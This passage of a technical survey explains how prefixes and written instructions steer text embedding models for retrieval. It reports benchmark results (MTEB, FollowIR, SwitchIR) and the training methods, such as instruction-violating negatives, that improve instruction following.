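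Pan, Fei and colleagues (2023) argue in *I3* that putting an instruction in front of the query changes the input the encoder was trained on and may damage its existing abilities. Their system instead freezes the original query and document encoders and adds a small module, which combines the instruction with the query's vectors from an early layer and feeds the result into a later layer. The connections to this module start at zero, so the retriever initially works exactly as before. The module resembles an adapter, except that one module serves all tasks and a written instruction specifies the task.

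Pan and colleagues also train with wrong instructions. One part of their loss holds the query and correct document fixed and compares the score under the right instruction with the scores under unrelated ones. With one wrong instruction, a model that ignores the instruction produces the same score for both, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If the right instruction raises the score from 4 to 5, the loss falls to 0.31. A format code or task marker could be trained the same way, but free sentences provide many more wrong examples.

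### From a few hundred tasks to many thousands

The range of instructions a model can follow depends partly on the range it was trained on. *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that INSTRUCTOR, another early model with written instructions, was trained on 330 English datasets. Wang and colleagues considered this too narrow and had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 generate tasks, then queries and documents for each. This produced 500,000 examples with 150,000 different instructions in 93 languages. They used the data to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a text generator with 7 billion parameters, into an embedding model called E5-mistral.

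E5-mistral takes its instruction in much the same form as Qwen3-Embedding, and only in front of the query.

Wang and colleagues also trained two more versions of the model, one with a fixed prefix for the type of task and one with nothing in front of the query. They trained all three on the same data. The scores are from MTEB.

| In front of the query | Retrieval | Classification | Sentence similarity | All 56 datasets |
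|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.2 | 72.3 | 76.7 | 60.3 |
| Task-type prefix | 52.7 | 71.1 | 73.8 | 60.3 |
| Written instruction | 52.2 | 78.3 | 81.2 | 64.5 |

For retrieval, the fixed prefix did as well as the written instruction, and both beat using neither by at least 4 points. In every other category, the written instruction beat using neither, but the fixed prefix did worse. This may be because most of the retrieval tasks have a similar goal, which is to find a text that answers or supports the query. Classification tasks differ more. One is about the sentiment of a review and another is about whether a comment is toxic, and a shared prefix doesn't indicate which property matters.

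### What current models ask for

Tsukagoshi and Sasano sort current embedding models that take a prompt into two groups. Models that take written instructions are usually built from large language models, which can already interpret a description of a task. Those with fixed prefixes are usually built from smaller encoders such as BERT, and have to learn what each prefix means from the text pairs they train on. TART-dual's mixed results fit this division, since it used written instructions with a BERT-sized encoder.

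Both kinds remain in use. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2026) studied how far developers can compress embeddings from five models. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, gte-Qwen2 and E5-mistral use instructions and have 7 billion parameters or more, while E5 and a later version of Nomic Embed use prefixes. SPECTER2 is an example of the third option, an adapter for each use.

Besides changing how documents rank, a prompt can change the intrinsic dimension of a model's embeddings, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. Tsukagoshi and Sasano estimated it for the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts embedded under prompts for different uses. For the large model gte-Qwen2, it was 11 with instructions for clustering, 22 for classification and 32 for search queries. The prefixes in Nomic Embed had a smaller effect, with values of 26, 28 and 35 for the same three uses.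 Instructions to group or classify texts apparently make gte-Qwen2 discard distinctions needed for search.

The instruction affects how much storage an embedding requires. Kisako and colleagues reduced gte-Qwen2's embeddings to less than 0.01 percent of their original size, about 11 bits each. The reduced embeddings kept 99.5 percent of their classification score but only 5.9 percent of their retrieval score. The instructions can't explain all of the difference, because several of the classification tasks had only two possible labels, so a few bits could be enough. But someone who embeds a collection under a classification instruction should not expect to use the same vectors for search later.

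The choice between a prefix and an instruction depends mostly on how much the tasks vary. The prefix "query:" always has the same meaning in E5, so a developer can write it into the software once. That is enough for a help desk where every search matches a question to an answer. A lawyer who wants court rulings that conflict with a contract clause needs an instruction, because no fixed prefix names that relation. But the model may respond to the instruction's subject, "contracts", and miss the word "conflict". TART-full's results got worse when Asai and colleagues gave it inaccurate instructions.

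## How reliably do prefixes and instructions steer an embedding?

Using the wrong format code in SciRepEval lowered one classification score by about a third. A wrong written instruction often lowers scores much less. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Prompt Should Do More* that embedding models could score as well with an instruction for an unrelated task, or even a string of random keystrokes, as with one that fits the task.

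One study tested how well eight embedding models, with 308 million to 7.6 billion parameters, could find the answers to science questions and match English sentences to their translations in eight languages. Each query began with one of 47 instructions or, for translation only, one of four more that named the target language. Some instructions fit the task, such as "Retrieve the answer to the question." Others told the model to group documents, judge the sentiment of reviews or write a story, and one was the nonsense string "asdfjkl qpwoeiru zxcvbnm".

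Seven of the 47 instructions fit the science questions, and between one and four of these ranked in the top seven, depending on the model. Chance would put one there, and all seven would rank there if fit alone determined the score. Octen-Embedding-8B, one of the best models on this task, had random keystrokes among its top instructions. In translation, the fitting instructions took between 33 and 65 percent of the top places.

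Relevant instructions still scored higher as a group. For Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on the science questions, the effect size means that a relevant instruction picked at random beats an unrelated one about 80 percent of the time. The difference was statistically significant for all eight models in translation and for seven of them on the science questions. But relevance explained at most about 10 percent of the variation in scores, except for F2LLM-v2-4B on the science questions, where it explained 27 percent.

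### Where an instruction moves the query

To find out what the instructions do, Myntti and colleagues compared three embeddings: Q for the query alone, PQ for the query with an instruction, and A for the correct answer. They used three measures, each averaged over all queries:

- Similarity improvement is cos(PQ, A) − cos(Q, A), the gain in cosine similarity to the answer.
- Displacement is 1 − cos(PQ, Q), which measures how far the instruction moves the query.
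- Angulation is the cosine of the angle between the line from Q to PQ and the line from Q to A. It is 1 if the query moves straight toward the answer, 0 if it moves at right angles to that line, and negative if it moves away.

Suppose Q is (1, 0, 0) and A is (0.6, 0.8, 0), so their similarity is 0.6. Two instructions move the query to different places:

| Query with instruction | Displacement | Similarity improvement | Angulation |
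|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.2 | −0.12 | 0.14 |

Both instructions move the query equally far, but only the first moves it closer to the answer. Being closer doesn't guarantee a better ranking, because wrong answers may lie in the same direction.

In seven of the eight models, the instructions that moved the query least tended to score highest on the science questions, apparently because they did the least damage. The rank correlations between displacement and score in those models ranged from −0.59 to −0.85. In Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, most of the retrieval instructions made questions less similar to their answers.

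Translation instructions had a more distinctive effect. For several models, angulation and the test score together distinguished relevant instructions from unrelated ones almost perfectly. Myntti and colleagues suggest that training on a mixture of tasks exposes models to somewhat more varied wrong answers for translation, which teaches them to take the requested language into account.

### Adding a paraphrase to the answers

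As in most benchmarks, the collection searched in these tests contains only possible answers, so a model can do well by returning whatever is closest to the question. Myntti and colleagues made the test harder by adding paraphrases of each query, which they call distractors, to the collection.

In the example above, a paraphrase of the question might be at (0.96, 0, 0.28). If an instruction moves the query only a little, to (0.96, 0.28, 0), the query's similarity is 0.92 to the paraphrase and 0.80 to the answer, so the paraphrase ranks first. If the instruction moves the query to (0.8, 0.6, 0), the similarities are 0.77 and 0.96, and the answer ranks first. An instruction that moves the query only a little can therefore do well on the ordinary test and fail on this one.

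The next table shows how often six of the models ranked the correct text first. Each figure is for the instruction that worked best, and the translation figures are also for the easiest language.

| Model | Science questions | With paraphrases | Translation | With paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2LLM-v2-4B | 21.4% | 6.2% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 14.9% | 0.5% | 99.2% | 67.1% |
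| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 11.2% | 3.8% | 99.4% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 5.9% | 0.7% | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| harrier-oss-v1-0.6b | 10.6% | 0.7% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 7.4% | 0.7% | 99.4% | 95.4% |

The science questions were already hard, and the paraphrases eliminated most of the correct results. In translation, two of the smaller models lost almost nothing, so an embedding model can follow at least this kind of instruction.

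The test is strict because it counts only the first result. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the correct paragraph first for only 1.4 percent of questions once the collection included paraphrases, but it ranked that paragraph in the top five for 77.8 percent. The low first-place rate therefore matters much less to someone who reads several results or passes them all to a chatbot.

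### Forty wordings for one task

Reliable steering also means that rewording an instruction shouldn't change the result much. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six models on 11 English datasets for search, classification, clustering and sentence similarity. They had language models write about 40 short instructions for each dataset and checked that the instructions fit the task.

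Variation here means the standard deviation of a model's scores divided by their mean. For example, a variation of 5 percent around a mean of 60 points is a standard deviation of 3 points. The median variation was 2 to 6 percent, but for the BGE models it reached 30 to 45 percent on some datasets. Tsukagoshi and Sasano classify BGE as a model that takes fixed prefixes, so it may not have been trained on freely worded instructions.

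Even moderate variation can change a ranking. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave one model its best wording on every task and all the others their worst. Any of the six models could come first this way, including bge-small, which came last with the default instructions. This is an upper limit on the effect, because developers on a real leaderboard can only choose the wording for their own model. When bge-large got its best wording and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third.

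Most models' published scores were above the median for the 40 wordings, so a user who writes an ordinary instruction can expect a somewhat lower score. But on a dataset of tweets, the BGE models' published scores were near the bottom of the range.

The models had at most 0.6 billion parameters, so larger ones may be less sensitive. The study also covered only English, and about 40 wordings is a small sample for estimating variation. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that users can benefit from the variation, since trying a few wordings raised scores by up to 10 percentage points.

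A model can be sensitive to the wording of an instruction without following it. For example, changing "find" to "retrieve" may change the model's score even though it returns the wrong kind of document with either word.

### Relevant and random prompts

A relevant prompt might improve an embedding even if the model was never trained on instructions, because ordinary text contains similar patterns, such as a question about a film followed by an opinion. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) tested this idea with three older models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*

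Researchers wrote five prompts for each of four tasks: detecting toxic comments, judging sentiment, identifying topics and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote five more prompts containing only random words, such as "bustling like innate face important grind stretch rhythm". They put each prompt in front of texts from eight datasets and trained a simple classifier on the embeddings.

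The prompt's relevance had no consistent effect. On toxic comments and film reviews, BERT's embeddings generally improved with any prompt, even random words, while GPT-2's got worse. On topics, even relevant prompts did not significantly improve BERT's embeddings. A second measure, which compares clusters of embeddings with the correct labels, gave similar results. For one version of BERT's embeddings of film reviews, the score was 88.4 without a prompt and 88.7 with either random words or a sentiment prompt.

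The prompts had an effect only when the model processed them together with the text. When Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy embedded the prompt separately and averaged it with the text's embedding, the differences between prompts disappeared. This is expected, because averaging shifts every text's embedding by the same amount, and a linear classifier can cancel out that shift.

These results are weak evidence about current embedding models, which are trained on instructions. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that such models respond to the type of task. They measured isotropy, or how evenly the embeddings spread in all directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the same Wikipedia texts, gte-Qwen2's isotropy was 0.005 with classification instructions and 0.078 with search query instructions. Nomic Embed's prefixes made a smaller difference, 0.16 against 0.21.

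Low isotropy and a low intrinsic dimension mean that much of the embedding is redundant. gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3 on classification with only the first 2 of its 3,584 numbers, compared with 75.7 for E5-large with all 1,024. For clustering, cutting the embeddings to 128 numbers lowered gte-Qwen2's score by 0.8 points and E5-large's by about 13.

An instruction can therefore greatly change the overall geometry of the embeddings, even though Myntti and colleagues found that it often fails to move a question toward its answer. Both can be true because distinguishing a classification instruction from a search instruction is easier than working out exactly which documents a search instruction describes. Tsukagoshi and Sasano used only instructions for real tasks, so it is unclear how much random keystrokes would have changed the geometry.

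### When the instruction decides which document is right

Many benchmarks use the same instruction for every query in a dataset, so a model can ignore it and still score well. *FollowIR* (Weller, Chang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that keeps the query the same but changes the instruction so that some documents become irrelevant.

The instructions come from TREC, a series of search evaluations organized by the US standards agency NIST, in which professional assessors judge documents by detailed written criteria. For a query about how the Channel Tunnel has affected British life, for example, documents about changes to other transport links count as relevant, but documents about construction costs don't. Annotators added conditions to the criteria for 104 queries, aiming to make about half of the relevant documents irrelevant.

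The benchmark's main score, p-MRR, measures how the ranks of these newly irrelevant documents change. If a document moves down from rank r to rank s, it scores 1 − r/s, and if it moves up, it scores s/r − 1. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100, so a document that drops from rank 2 to rank 8 scores 75, one that rises from 8 to 2 scores −75, and one that drops from 99 to 100 scores only 1. A model that ignores the change in instructions scores 0.

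| Model | How it works | p-MRR |
|---|---|---|
| TART-dual | Embeddings | −5.0 |
| E5-mistral | Embeddings | −3.5 |
| OpenAI v3 Large | Embeddings | −2.7 |
| BM25 | Word matching | −2.1 |
| Google Gecko | Embeddings | +2.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Reads query and document together | +10.1 |
| FollowIR-7B | Reads query and document together, trained on such instructions | +12.2 |

Most of the embedding models scored below zero, so on average the unwanted documents moved up in the ranking. Weller and colleagues explain that these models use instructions for keywords. An instruction to exclude construction costs adds the words "construction costs" to the query, which can make documents about those costs rank higher.

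Later embedding models score higher. In *When Direction Matters* (Wu and Zhang, 2026), the Qwen3 embedding models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 2.6, 10.3 and 7.9, respectively. Promptriever, a 2024 embedding model trained specifically to follow instructions, scored 12.8. The highest recent score is 13.9, for an encoder in *Dual-View Training for Instruction-Following Information Retrieval* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

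Small differences between papers mean little, because scores for the same model vary from paper to paper. Zeng and colleagues report 5.1 rather than 2.6 for the smallest Qwen3 model, and E5-mistral scored −3.5 in the original test but 0.0 in Wu and Zhang's. Even the best scores reflect modest changes in ranking. A score of 12, for example, corresponds to moving an unwanted document from rank 22 to rank 25.

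Following instructions and finding good results are separate abilities. *Can Instructed Retrieval Models Really Support Exploration?* (Maheshwari, Mysore and Zamani, 2026) used p-MRR to evaluate searches for papers with a similar background, method or result. SPECTER2 doesn't take such instructions, so it returns the same ranking for all three and has a p-MRR of 0, however good that ranking is. According to Wu and Zhang, the study found that models with better rankings didn't necessarily respond more to the instructions.

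### Reversing a relation

A model can do fairly well on FollowIR by detecting words that occur in one document but not another. Wu and Zhang's benchmark, SwitchIR, also includes cases where this doesn't work. Each test has one query, two documents and two opposite instructions, so each document is correct under one instruction and wrong under the other.

There are three kinds of test. In the easiest, the instructions name different attributes, such as "for teen users" and "for adult users". In the second, both instructions contain the same words but swap what to include and exclude. For example, one might include pricing information and exclude safety warnings, while the other does the reverse. In the third, the instructions reverse a relation. One might specify passages about stress causing insomnia, and the other passages about insomnia causing stress.

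For the second and third kinds, a model passes only if it chooses the correct document under both opposite instructions, each worded two ways. Guessing would pass 6.25 percent of the time. The table shows average scores for seven models that embed queries and documents separately, tested on texts made from templates and on more natural ones.

| Test | Template texts | Natural texts |
|---|---|---|
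| Different attribute | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| Include and exclude swapped | 92.3% | 67.9% |
| Relation reversed | 1.5% | 8.4% |

On the template texts with a reversed relation, the models did worse than guessing because they tended to pick the same document whatever the instruction. A model that always picks the same document gets half of the single choices right but never passes the full test.

FollowIR scores did not predict these results. Of the six models that Wu and Zhang compared on both benchmarks, Promptriever had the highest FollowIR score but passed none of the reversal tests on template texts. E5-mistral scored 0.0 on FollowIR and passed 4.5 percent of those tests.

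Wu and Zhang divide the difference between the two documents' scores into two parts. The first, b, is the model's average preference for one document across the two instructions. The second, r, is the part that changes when the instruction reverses the relation. The correct document leads by r + b under one instruction and by r − b under the other, so the model is right both times only if r is greater than the absolute value of b. If b is 0.03 and r is 0.02, the correct document leads by 0.05 under the first instruction but trails by 0.01 under the second, because the model's response to the instruction is in the right direction but too small to outweigh its preference.

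Wu and Zhang calculated both parts for four models. On natural texts, r was positive but too small in 46 to 59 percent of cases, and large enough in 14 to 33 percent. They conclude that models usually fail because they respond too weakly. On template texts, however, r was positive but too small in at most 37 percent of cases and large enough in at most 26 percent. The model therefore responded in the wrong direction or not at all in at least 37 percent of cases, which suggests that this was the main cause of failure on template texts.

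### Lack of ability or lack of training?

These failures may occur because embedding models can't use detailed instructions, or because their training and tests never required them to. Most of the evidence points to training, although ability does seem to limit smaller models.

In *Promptriever*, Weller, Van Durme and colleagues (2024) used the same base model and training recipe as the earlier RepLLaMA, but added a written instruction to each of about 490,000 search queries. A comparison model trained with only this change ignored the instructions, because the correct passage for each query stayed the same.

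They therefore had a language model write passages that match the query but violate the instruction. With these passages as negatives, the FollowIR score rose from RepLLaMA's −3.1 to 11.2, while performance on ordinary searches barely changed (55.0 against 54.9 on BEIR). TART's training also included negatives that violate the instruction, but its instructions described a whole dataset rather than a single query, which may be why TART-dual did so poorly on FollowIR.

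Zeng and colleagues went further and used each wrong passage a second time as a correct one. A language model wrote a new instruction that made the correct passage wrong and the wrong one correct. A fixed preference for either passage then fails under one of the instructions. They trained an encoder with 305 million parameters on four sets of data:

| Training data | Examples | FollowIR p-MRR | General search score |
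|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 480,000 | 5.2 | 21.3 |
| Half original, half reversed | 480,000 | 7.6 | 19.7 |
| Half original, half without instructions | 880,000 | 5.3 | 20.9 |
| Half original, half reversed | 880,000 | 8.3 | 21.4 |

Nearly doubling the data with ordinary search examples did almost nothing for instruction following (third row). On another benchmark, where instructions specify document length, these examples did harm, with a p-MRR of −23.2 compared with 31.9 for the reversed instructions. Zeng and colleagues argue that ordinary examples reward the model for matching the query regardless of the instruction. This would help explain why large general-purpose models, which train on a lot of ordinary search data, can be poor at following instructions.

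Myntti and colleagues used a similar method with paraphrases. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on SQuAD with two instructions for each question. When the instruction was to find an answer, the paragraph containing the answer was correct and a paraphrase of the question could be a negative. When the instruction was to find an equivalent question, the roles were reversed. They included such a negative in only half of the examples because texts so close to the query can dominate the loss.

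| Texts added to the collection | Correct paragraph first, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 70.6% |
| Unrelated questions | 68.5% | 70.2% |
| Paraphrases of the queries | 1.4% | 47.0% |

Training on the same data without these negatives did not improve scores on the paraphrase test, so the data alone was not enough. A separate model fine-tuned for translation improved from 10.2 to 56.9 percent with paraphrases in the collection. Scores on a general benchmark of 41 tasks changed little. All 185,254 paraphrases for the study cost about $10, and each model trained for about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

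But the improvement didn't carry over to the science questions. With paraphrases in the collection, the model fine-tuned on SQuAD ranked the correct answer first for only 0.3 percent of them, up from 0.0 percent before fine-tuning. The model may also have learned partly to prefer paragraphs to questions, because its performance on SQuAD improved by 33 percentage points even with the vague instruction "Find documents related to the topic", which a paraphrased question also satisfies.

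Wu and Zhang tested more directly whether this kind of training generalizes. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on five kinds of relation, such as cause and effect or earlier and later, and tested them on a sixth. On template texts, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 0 to 92.5 percent on the held-out relation, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model improved from 0 to 35.7 percent. On natural texts, the larger model reached 70.1 percent and the smaller one 13.5 percent. When trained on a single relation, the larger model learned it almost perfectly on template texts but passed only 28 percent of the tests on the other relations.

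The larger model clearly could represent these relations, but its original training hadn't taught it to use them. The smaller model's results suggest a limit, at least with only 350 groups of training examples. Size matters less for simpler instructions. The encoder that scored 13.9 on FollowIR was much smaller than the 7-billion-parameter Promptriever.

Compressing each text into one embedding may also contribute to the problem. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reads the query and document together passed 47 percent of the reversal tests on natural texts, while the embedding model of the same size passed 10 percent. Neither model was trained specifically for the test.

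An embedding model can also follow an instruction better if it first generates an analysis of the instruction. The 4-billion-parameter model in *GEM* (Shen and Macdonald, 2026) writes a short analysis of what the user wants, then embeds the query together with that analysis. It scored 11.7 on FollowIR, compared with 6.8 for an ordinary embedding model built from the same language model.

Reasoning accounts for only part of this gain. GEM still scored 9.5 with its reasoning switched off, so its training had also made it better at following instructions directly. GEM's analyses don't help every model. When Shen and Macdonald added them to Promptriever's queries, Promptriever's score fell from 11.2 to 9.6, probably because it had never trained on such text. GEM embeds documents without any analysis, so it still needs only one index, but it has to write an analysis for every query, which makes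 searches slower.
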